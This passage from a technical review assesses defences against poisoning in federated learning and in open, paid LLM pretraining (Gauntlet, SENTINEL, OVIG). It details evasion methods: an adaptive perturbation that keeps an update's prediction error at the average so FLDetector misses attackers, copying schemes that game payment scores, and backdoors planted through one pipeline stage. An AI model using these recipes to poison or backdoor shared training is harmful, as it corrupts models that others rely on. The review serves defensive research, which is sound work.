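The way researchers divide a dataset mattered almost as much as the choice of dataset. One common method assigns each participant to a group with a main class. Everyone still holds every class and about the same number of examples, and members of a group hold similar data. The Dirichlet method varies both the classes and the amount of data, which is closer to what Khan and colleagues found in real federated datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, at the most uneven setting of each method, the trimmed mean gave these results:

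| Division of data | No attack | Trim attack |
|---|---|---|
| Main class for each group | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet | 86% | 59% |

A stronger attack, which optimises its false update again in every round, reduced accuracy on the Dirichlet data to 51%.

FedRecover repairs a model after a detector has identified the attackers. It replays the training without them, estimating most of the remaining participants' updates to reduce communication. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 80% after an attack to 91%, close to the original 92%. It fell further short on harder datasets, by 11 points on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10.

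Its results also show that detection errors can limit recovery from an attack. On FEMNIST, the attack had reduced accuracy from 82% to 66%. When the detector missed 30% of attackers and wrongly removed 30% of honest participants, FedRecover raised accuracy only to 67%.

FLDetector compares each participant's update with a prediction based on that participant's past updates. In its original paper, it missed no attackers on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues made the task slightly harder by adding small perturbations to the images or labels. FLDetector still made no errors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it missed every attacker on FEMNIST. They attribute this failure to the greater differences between honest participants on FEMNIST, which make a false update easier to hide.

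### Attacks designed for the detector

An adaptive test uses an attack designed to get past the defence being tested. Without one, an experiment shows only that the defence stops attacks that weren't designed to beat it. A real attacker can read the published method and change tactics, so good results against a fixed list of attacks are weak evidence of security.

Khan and colleagues' adaptive attack on FLDetector is simple. Each attacker calculates the update that the server expects from it and adds a perturbation:

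update = last update + predicted change + P

The prediction error that the server measures is then exactly the length of P. The attacker sets this length to the average error, which makes the attacker's suspicion score look ordinary, and can still choose P's direction. The table gives results with 20% of participants malicious. Each cell shows the share of honest participants wrongly flagged, then the share of attackers missed.

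| Dataset | One gradient per round | Several local steps per round |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% / 100% | 1% / 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62% / 30% | 6% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% / 33% | 17% / 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

In the top left cell, a server with 100 participants would have removed 36 honest ones and none of the 20 attackers. Khan and colleagues also tried smaller shares of attackers. FLDetector missed every attacker in 20 of the 32 combinations of dataset, algorithm and attacker share, and caught every attacker in only two.

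These figures don't include the accuracy of the resulting models, so they don't show whether the attacks that got past a detector did any damage. The limit on P may still restrict how far an attacker can push the model in one round, although repeated pushes in the same direction would add up over many rounds.

The attack needs less inside knowledge than the experiments provided, which gave the attackers every honest update. An attacker who takes part in every round knows its own last update and can estimate the predicted change from the models that the server sends out. It could also estimate the usual prediction error on devices it controls.

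A successful adaptive attack proves that a defence has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the search for attacks was poor. The designers of a defence often run these tests themselves and have little incentive to search hard. FLTrust's designers searched only a small part of the possible attacks.

### Rankings that change with the data and the algorithm

Comparing many defences under the same conditions removes some of these differences between papers. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in their benchmark *SoK*, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 with both IID and uneven data. They repeated the tests with two training algorithms, one with a single local step per round and one with several, for a total of 2,040 combinations.

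The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight attacks, most of them meant to damage the model as a whole. DnC is the only method in the table that earlier sections did not mention. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards the updates furthest along it.

| Defence | One step, IID | One step, uneven | Several steps, IID | Several steps, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
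| Plain averaging | 57% | 51% | 64% | 57% |
| Multi-Krum | 67% | 46% | 74% | 72% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 71% | 61% | 72% | 71% |
| SignGuard | 72% | 45% | 73% | 73% |
| FLAME | 75% | 52% | 75% | 68% |
| DnC | 75% | 52% | 77% | 75% |
| FLTrust | 75% | 69% | 73% | 71% |

With one step per round and uneven data, FLTrust was clearly the best of the 17 defences, while Multi-Krum and SignGuard did worse than plain averaging. With several local steps, the defences differed much less, and DnC overtook FLTrust. Zhang and colleagues suggest that several local steps cancel small deviations and make large ones stand out. But the one-step and several-step experiments also used different numbers of participants and shares of attackers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of local steps.

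FoolsGold's results varied even more. On uneven MNIST data, it reached 81% with one step per round, second only to FLTrust. With several steps, it reached 42%, below the 57% of plain averaging. It failed to run on CIFAR-10 because its settings did not carry over.

FLTrust's advantage also depended on the type of attack. The following figures are average success rates for seven attacks, mostly backdoors, designed to cause specific errors.

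| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 77% | 58% |
| FLTrust | 19% | 46% |
| FLAME | 22% | 18% |
| SignGuard | 34% | 37% |
| Multi-Krum | 33% | 9% |

FLTrust was the best defence on MNIST but stopped few of these attacks on CIFAR-10, where Multi-Krum did best. Unlike most of the other defences, FLTrust also has the advantage of a clean dataset on the server with the same distribution as the training data.

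The benchmark results complicate Khan and colleagues' criticism of simple attacks. Random noise and reversed updates were among the most damaging attacks on average, because they cause large errors in any defence that lets them through. The A Little Is Enough attack was almost harmless on CIFAR-10, where average accuracy was 70% with the attack and 71% without it, because its standard formula chose too small a shift. A sophisticated attack with default settings can therefore be a weaker test of a defence than plain noise.

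None of the 17 defences in the benchmark scores updates mainly by their effect on the loss, so the benchmark can't show how the loss score compares with direction. The main evidence for that comparison comes from papers that propose their own loss-based methods. The benchmark also reports only accuracy and attack success, not how many honest updates each defence removed.

### Different kinds of uneven data

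Participants' data can be non-IID in several ways, and a defence that copes with one may fail on another. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared nine published defences with its own method, GeminiGuard, on IID data and five kinds of non-IID data. The server picked 10 of 100 participants in each round, and 20% of the participants were malicious. The table shows the average success rate of five backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10.

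| Division of data | FLTrust | FLAME | FLDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| Main class for each group | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| Noise added to the images | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| Dirichlet | 12% | 16% | 17% |
| Two classes per participant | 15% | 26% | 19% |
| Different amounts of data | 15% | 21% | 42% |

According to Lyu and colleagues, the original papers on all three defences tested only one kind of uneven data, in which the data is divided by main class. All three defences did nearly as well on it as on IID data. This agrees with Khan and colleagues' finding that dividing data this way makes many participants' data alike, and suggests that the original tests on uneven data were easier than they appeared.

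GeminiGuard clusters participants by their model parameters, using direction and distance, and then compares how their models process a few examples held by the server. It kept backdoor success to 1% or less in every case. Rates this low are questionable because clean models in these experiments misclassified 31% to 37% of the CIFAR-10 images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 4% of triggered images would be classified as the attacker's class even without a backdoor.

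Lyu and colleagues tested GeminiGuard against an adaptive attacker that trained its model to contain the backdoor while keeping both its parameters and its internal responses close to those of honest models. The attack worked well without GeminiGuard and much less well with it, but no independent group has yet confirmed the result.

Absolute success rates don't carry over between studies, even on the same dataset. The IBA attack succeeded every time against FLAME and FLDetector in Dao and colleagues' tests, but in Lyu and colleagues' tests it succeeded 5% to 27% of the time against FLAME and 4% to 47% of the time against FLDetector.

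### Attackers with few devices and little knowledge

Many of these retests may be too harsh on the defences. They commonly let the attacker control a fifth of the participants, and some also let it see every honest update. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacker shares that high implausible for a large, well-guarded phone network.

Khan and colleagues tested smaller shares of malicious users with a language model trained on posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users, 50 of whom took part in each round. An untargeted attack did serious damage under plain averaging when 20% of users, or more than 60,000 devices, were malicious. At low shares, the attack had no effect even without a defence on the server. The paper gives the upper limit for this as 5% in one passage and 2% in another.

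When 2% of clients are malicious, an average round includes one attacker. A detector with the error rates from the example above would remove, on average, 0.9 malicious updates and 4.9 honest ones per round to prevent an attack that does no measurable harm. An operator might reasonably go without a detector in this case, at least against untargeted attacks. This reasoning does not apply to backdoors, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a handful of attackers can plant one in a very large network.

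*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) warns that some attacks look strong in controlled experiments but are brittle in deployment, and that some defences look effective only because the benchmark is unrealistic. It treats uneven data, differences between devices and failed connections as part of the problem a defence must solve. It recommends that researchers test attacks under a common set of realistic conditions and report effectiveness, stability over time and effect on normal accuracy together.

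A large share of attackers is realistic in a small group of organisations, since one compromised hospital out of four is already 25%. Krum's guarantee does not cover even one attacker in a group of four. Hospitals also hold very different amounts of data. In Malkani's skin-image experiment, the largest of the six centres had more than half of the total weight when the server weighted participants by the amount of data they held. The weighted median therefore followed that centre alone, even with no attack. When that centre was malicious, the attack itself lowered accuracy by 25 points, compared with 3.8 under the unweighted median, and left the model close to guessing.

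## Loss and gradient checks in language-model training open to strangers

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, usually takes place in a single organisation's data centres. Some groups now pretrain models over the internet with anyone who wants to join, and pay participants for useful work. Because anyone can join, a large share of participants could realistically be hostile.

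In other ways, open training is easier to defend than federated learning. The training text is public, so whoever checks the updates can measure the loss on as much of it as they like. Participants also draw on the same pool of text, so an honest update seldom looks suspicious just because its sender holds rare data.

Payment adds a new problem because some participants want the money without doing the computation. They can copy another participant's update, or register one machine as ten. A copied update lowers the loss and points in a good direction, so a test for harmful updates will pass it. But averaging ten copies of one update removes no more noise than using it once, and the operator pays for work that nobody did.

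### How Gauntlet scores an update

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gauntlet, which runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own tokens. In each round, participants upload their pseudo-gradients to cloud storage that everyone can read. A validator, which has put up tokens as a deposit, scores the pseudo-gradients and posts the scores to the blockchain, where they determine each participant's pay.

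The main test, LossScore, measures how far the loss falls on a random sample of training text when the validator applies one participant's pseudo-gradient by itself. It is Zeno's score without the penalty on length. Lidin and colleagues set the step size for the test to a fixed fraction of the learning rate, because a single update is noisier than the average. When they tested with larger steps, more updates scored below zero and the ranking of participants became less consistent. (Their pseudocode uses the full learning rate instead, so it is unclear which version the validators ran.)

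A participant running the standard script processes about 400,000 tokens per round. If the gradient noise scale is a million tokens, the highest value Aach and colleagues measured, the noise in a plain gradient on that much text has about 1.6 times the norm of the true gradient, and two such gradients have an expected cosine of 0.29. They agree much more closely than gradients in most of the image experiments, which makes a single loss score more informative.

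The scores still vary greatly from one step to the next, even for a participant who changes nothing. The validator also has time to test only a few participants per round, so it can't simply average their scores. Suppose it tests A and C in one round, then A and B in the next, when every update happens to lower the loss less. B could then average lower than C even if their updates were equally good.

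| Participant | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.030 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| B | not tested | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| C | 0.020 | not tested | 0.020 |

C ranked first by average and B last, although B beat A and A beat C when the validator tested them side by side. Gauntlet therefore keeps only the ranking from each round. OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, uses these rankings to estimate each participant's standing.

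### Catching participants who copy

To discourage copying, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of text in every round. An update lowers the loss most on the text that produced it, so the validator compares the participant's score on the assigned text with its score on random text. It keeps a running average of the result:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

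Suppose γ is 0.9 and an honest participant does better on its assigned text in 80% of tests. Its μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Someone who registers ten accounts, trains one update on the first account's text and uploads it ten times also gets a μ of around 0.6 for the first account. The other nine accounts pass half their tests by chance, so their μ averages zero and typically varies by 0.23 in either direction.

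The validator multiplies μ by the OpenSkill rating to get a final score. It subtracts the lowest score from all the others, squares the results and divides the payments in proportion. In the example, if the lowest score is zero, a duplicate account earns about a seventh of what the first account earns when random variation favors the duplicate. Squaring also gives people a reason to pool their machines, because one account three units above the lowest score earns nine shares, while three accounts one unit above it earn three in total.

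A more careful copier might do better by downloading 15 of the public pseudo-gradients, averaging them, and mixing in a little training on its own assigned text. If the noise in each update is 1.6 times as long as the gradient and spread evenly over the parameters, one honest update has the right sign on about 74% of parameters, and the average of 15 has the right sign on about 99%. Gauntlet scores the signs of an update, so to first order the copied average would lower the loss about twice as much as an honest update and would rank above it. The main obstacle is time, because participants may upload only during a short window at the end of each round. Lidin and colleagues report no test of this strategy.

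Cheaper checks cover more participants. Late, missing or badly formatted uploads count as failures. Each participant also reports two values from every tensor (block of parameters) in its copy of the model, and the validator computes

SyncScore = average difference from the validator's values / learning rate

Every accepted update moves each parameter up or down by exactly one learning rate, so the score is roughly the number of steps a participant is behind. A score above 3 is a failure, and each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to 24% of its earlier value. These checks are good at finding faulty or slow machines, but an attacker can pass them all by keeping an accurate copy of the model and uploading harmful updates on time.

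### How much one bad update can do

The 15 participants with the highest scores each get a weight of one fifteenth, and the rest get none. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may still escape the tests, and that a participant may do damage with a single bad update, such as one enormous vector, before its score falls.

The system scales every update to the same length before averaging, as FLTrust does, so that a participant gains no influence by sending a larger one. After averaging, it keeps only the sign of each entry, so every parameter moves by a fixed amount. However, backdoors exploit parameters on which the honest values nearly cancel. If 14 honest values nearly cancel, a fifteenth from an attacker decides which way the parameter moves, and the parameter still moves by the full amount.

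Scaling doesn't help against a trusted participant who turns hostile and sends updates of ordinary length. If 25 participants are active and the validator tests five at random each round, a given participant has a 33% chance of going untested for five rounds. Even a negative loss score only lowers the participant's rating, whereas BANT would also exclude the update immediately.

### The first open run

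Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone with an internet connection could register, and the validators evaluated five participants per round. For comparison, they trained another model conventionally with the AdamW optimiser for the same number of steps. The open run's loss fell faster in the first half, which they take as a sign that participants were processing extra text or tuning their settings to earn more. The final models did about equally well. For example, both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage.

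The comparison is per step, not per token. The conventional model was trained on 120 billion tokens. The open run used between 100 and 200 billion, a range given because nobody could measure how much text each participant used.

A controlled simulation gives more direct evidence about the ratings. One of three simulated participants used twice the standard amount of text, one was three steps behind, and one followed the script. The ratings soon separated them in the right order, although their raw scores fluctuated widely. The simulation shows that Gauntlet can measure the quality of honest work. It does not show how well Gauntlet detects copying or attacks, because none of the participants did either.

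### Covenant-72B

The same group then trained a model 60 times as large in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). They kept the loss score, the OpenSkill ratings, the comparison of assigned with unassigned text and the quick checks, but changed how participants train. Each participant now takes 30 local steps per round, on about 11.8 million tokens, and uploads a compressed pseudo-gradient containing one in 64 of its values. The system scales these uploads relative to their median length and applies their average rather than only its signs.

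Participants were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which limited honest participation to people with expensive hardware, though someone who copied other participants' updates wouldn't need it. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used 16.9 of those updates, with a limit of 20 per round. At least 70 different accounts contributed over the whole run.

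The table compares the result with two models trained in data centres and with INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet by approved participants only. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 56.8% | 80.6% | 67.1% |
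| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 57.4% | 84.3% | 65.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 53.8% | 82.9% | 65.5% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 44.8% | 70.3% | 32.7% |

The models also differ in their training text, so the table can't isolate the effect of open participation. But it shows that strangers' updates, filtered by Gauntlet, can produce a model about as good as older ones of its size. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the Import AI newsletter, described the model as one people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

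It is much harder to judge detection from the run, because nobody knows how many of the 70 or more accounts were hostile or how skilled their owners were. If there were no attackers, the run would have succeeded without any filter. A few attackers might not have mattered either, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment with Stack Overflow users.

Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet filters out low-quality submissions and suspected copies, but they also kept more participants active than they needed so that a replacement was always ready. They don't say how many of the 7.5 unused updates per round were filtered out and how many were spares, so the figure doesn't show how well Gauntlet detects bad submissions. Good benchmark scores don't rule out a backdoor either. An operator could learn more by secretly entering accounts that copy or sabotage, and publishing how many the validator caught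 and how quickly.

The validator is another point of weakness, because a loss test protects a model only if the people who run the test are honest. In the first run, the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of accepted participants and the model checkpoints for newcomers. After the 72-billion-parameter run, the company behind it, Covenant AI, left Bittensor in a dispute over who controls the network. Covenant AI's founder called the promise that no single entity is in charge "a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. The dispute didn't involve a detected attack.

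### When no participant holds a whole update

Gauntlet requires every participant to train the entire model. Pipeline parallelism lowers that requirement by splitting the model into stages, each with a few layers. A worker receives activations, the intermediate results for a batch of text, from the previous stage, applies its own layers, and passes the results on. Gradients of the loss with respect to those activations then pass back through the stages in reverse order. A false activation or gradient directly enters the next worker's calculation, before any averaging that could dilute it.

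The loss can still help locate a bad worker. Suppose each stage has eight workers, each batch passes through one randomly chosen worker per stage, and one worker adds 0.8 to the loss of every batch it handles. The average loss over that worker's batches rises by 0.8. Workers in other stages share an eighth of their batches with it, so their averages rise by only 0.1. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes CLASP, a method of crediting paid contributors that also samples such pathways and assesses their losses.

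*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the stages to check the vectors that workers send. Each verifier keeps a running average of honest workers' activations, with a weight of 0.9 on the past and 0.1 on the current step, and a similar average of their gradients, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Unlike worker momentum, which smooths each participant's own vectors, these averages cover all the workers in a stage and serve as the reference for judging each of them. The verifier measures how far a new vector lies from the reference in four ways, one of which is the share of entries with the opposite sign. It flags a worker if any of the four measures is unusually high compared with the past 100 steps. A worker is banned after five violations, or immediately if a violation is extreme. If a vector was already corrupt when it reached a worker, the verifiers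 don't blame that worker for what follows.

The main tests used a language model with 600 million parameters, split into 16 stages with eight workers each. Two workers in each stage were malicious, and only a quarter of the attackers were active at any one time. The table gives some of the results.

| Attack | F1 score | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
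| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Noise added to activations | 88% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients altered as in A Little Is Enough | 88% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Reversed gradients | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Signs flipped in 1% of gradient entries | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

Dolatabadi and colleagues write in their introduction that F1 scores are consistently above 90%, but that holds for only 16 of the 24 attacks in this experiment. SENTINEL did not detect any participants who reversed gradients or flipped their signs, probably because gradients from different batches largely cancel. This leaves the running average close to zero, so a reversed gradient is about as far from it as the original was.

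They argue that attacks which escape detection do little harm. The results in the table broadly support this, since all the attacks that would have wrecked the model were caught. But a rise in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 means that the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability, which matters in an expensive training run.

Scores were lower on harder tests. With three of eight workers malicious and a mixture of attacks, F1 was 87% to 90% on three datasets, although the final loss stayed close to normal. F1 was 80% for a model with 4 billion parameters. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the detector caught every worker that sent old activations, but only 37.5% of the workers it flagged were malicious. Flagging every worker would have given the same result, since 37.5% of all the workers were malicious.

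The method also makes demanding assumptions. All workers must be honest for the first 1,000 of the 5,000 training steps, the first and last stages must always be honest, and malicious workers must make up less than half of every stage. When stages are small, the last condition can fail by chance even if far fewer than half of all workers are malicious. With 14 stages of eight workers each, the chance that at least one stage has four or more malicious workers is about 56% if a random 20% of workers are malicious, and about 7% if 10% are.

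The researchers also tested an attacker who keeps its own running average and sends vectors that drift away from it in a chosen direction. SENTINEL caught all of these. But the attack was far from subtle, since it drove the loss to 7.8 when undefended, and the attacker didn't adjust the strength of the drift to stay below the detection threshold.

SENTINEL doesn't address backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev et al., 2026) showed that an attacker who controls a single middle stage can plant a backdoor during post-training.

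### Keeping strangers away from the sensitive parts

Pluralis Research, the company behind SENTINEL, later opened a larger run to the public. In that run, 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, helped train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the loss stayed close to that of a conventional reference run.

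Much of the protection comes from limits on what contributors can do. They can join only the middle stages, and the company runs the first and last, as SENTINEL's threat model assumes. A gatekeeper checks that each machine is running the approved software. Workers in the same stage average their parameters every 20 steps, and only the company's machines calculate the averages. If a new worker's copy of the model is out of date, its parameters have zero weight in the averages for its first 500 steps.

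Because of these limits, security depends heavily on the software check. Each worker's weight in the average depends on how many examples it has processed, and the worker's own software keeps that count. A machine that got past the gatekeeper with altered software could overstate the count and gain influence. Workers also shut themselves down after repeated failures, but this removes only broken machines, because an attacker can delete the rule.

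### Repeating the work to check it

A more direct way to find out whether someone did the training they claim is to repeat part of it. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, designed such a check for a different setting, in which a customer pays one outside provider to fine-tune a model. The difficulty is that honest repetitions never match exactly. Computers round their results, and different processors add numbers in different orders, so small discrepancies build up. OVIG works as follows:

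1. The customer publishes the starting model, the data, the order of the batches and every other setting.
2. The provider trains the model and saves its state every s steps. It posts cryptographic fingerprints of the saved states, so it can't alter them later.
3. A random draw then selects some of the intervals between saved states, and a committee repeats the training in them.
4. For each interval, the committee computes two gradients on the same batch, one at the provider's end state and one at its own, and compares them entry by entry.
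5. It rejects the interval if the differences exceed limits measured in advance from honest runs on several kinds of processor.

The limits apply to a range of percentiles, not to the overall length of the difference. Suppose a gradient has a million entries, each off by 0.000001 through rounding, and the limits allow three times the normal difference. An attacker who changes 100 entries by 0.0001 makes the overall difference only 1.4 times as long, which would pass a test of length. But the largest single difference is 100 times its normal size, so OVIG would reject the gradient.

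In tests on language, image and text-to-image models, the committee's check rejected every interval in which the provider had skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, calculated at lower precision or altered the data. It rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals, even when the researchers reused limits from a different training setup. They also tested an attacker who knew the limits and added as much of a harmful gradient as those limits allowed. In a 4-billion-parameter language model, this attacker changed 86% of the predictions it targeted when there was no check and none under OVIG.

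Repeating the work is a much stricter test than measuring the loss, but it works only if the customer fixes every detail beforehand. Gauntlet deliberately lets participants use more text or better settings than the standard script, and this check would flag those improvements as cheating.

OVIG's results also apply only to the intervals that the committee opens. Su and colleagues recommend opening 5% to 10% of them, each 2,000 steps long. At 5%, checking by a committee of five increases computation by 14.3%. In a run of a million steps, that committee would open 25 of 500 intervals. A provider who cheats in every interval is certain to be caught, and one who cheats in ten has about a 40% chance of being caught. But in Su and colleagues' tests, 100 steps of manipulation were enough to change a chosen prediction, and an attacker who cheats in only one interval escapes detection 95% of the time.

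For that reason the provider must also pay a deposit, which it loses if the committee catches it cheating. Su and colleagues calculate that about $490 would be enough to make cheating unprofitable in their example. The amount depends on how much the attacker would gain. By their formula, a backdoor planted in one interval and worth $1 million to the provider would require a deposit of about $21 million.
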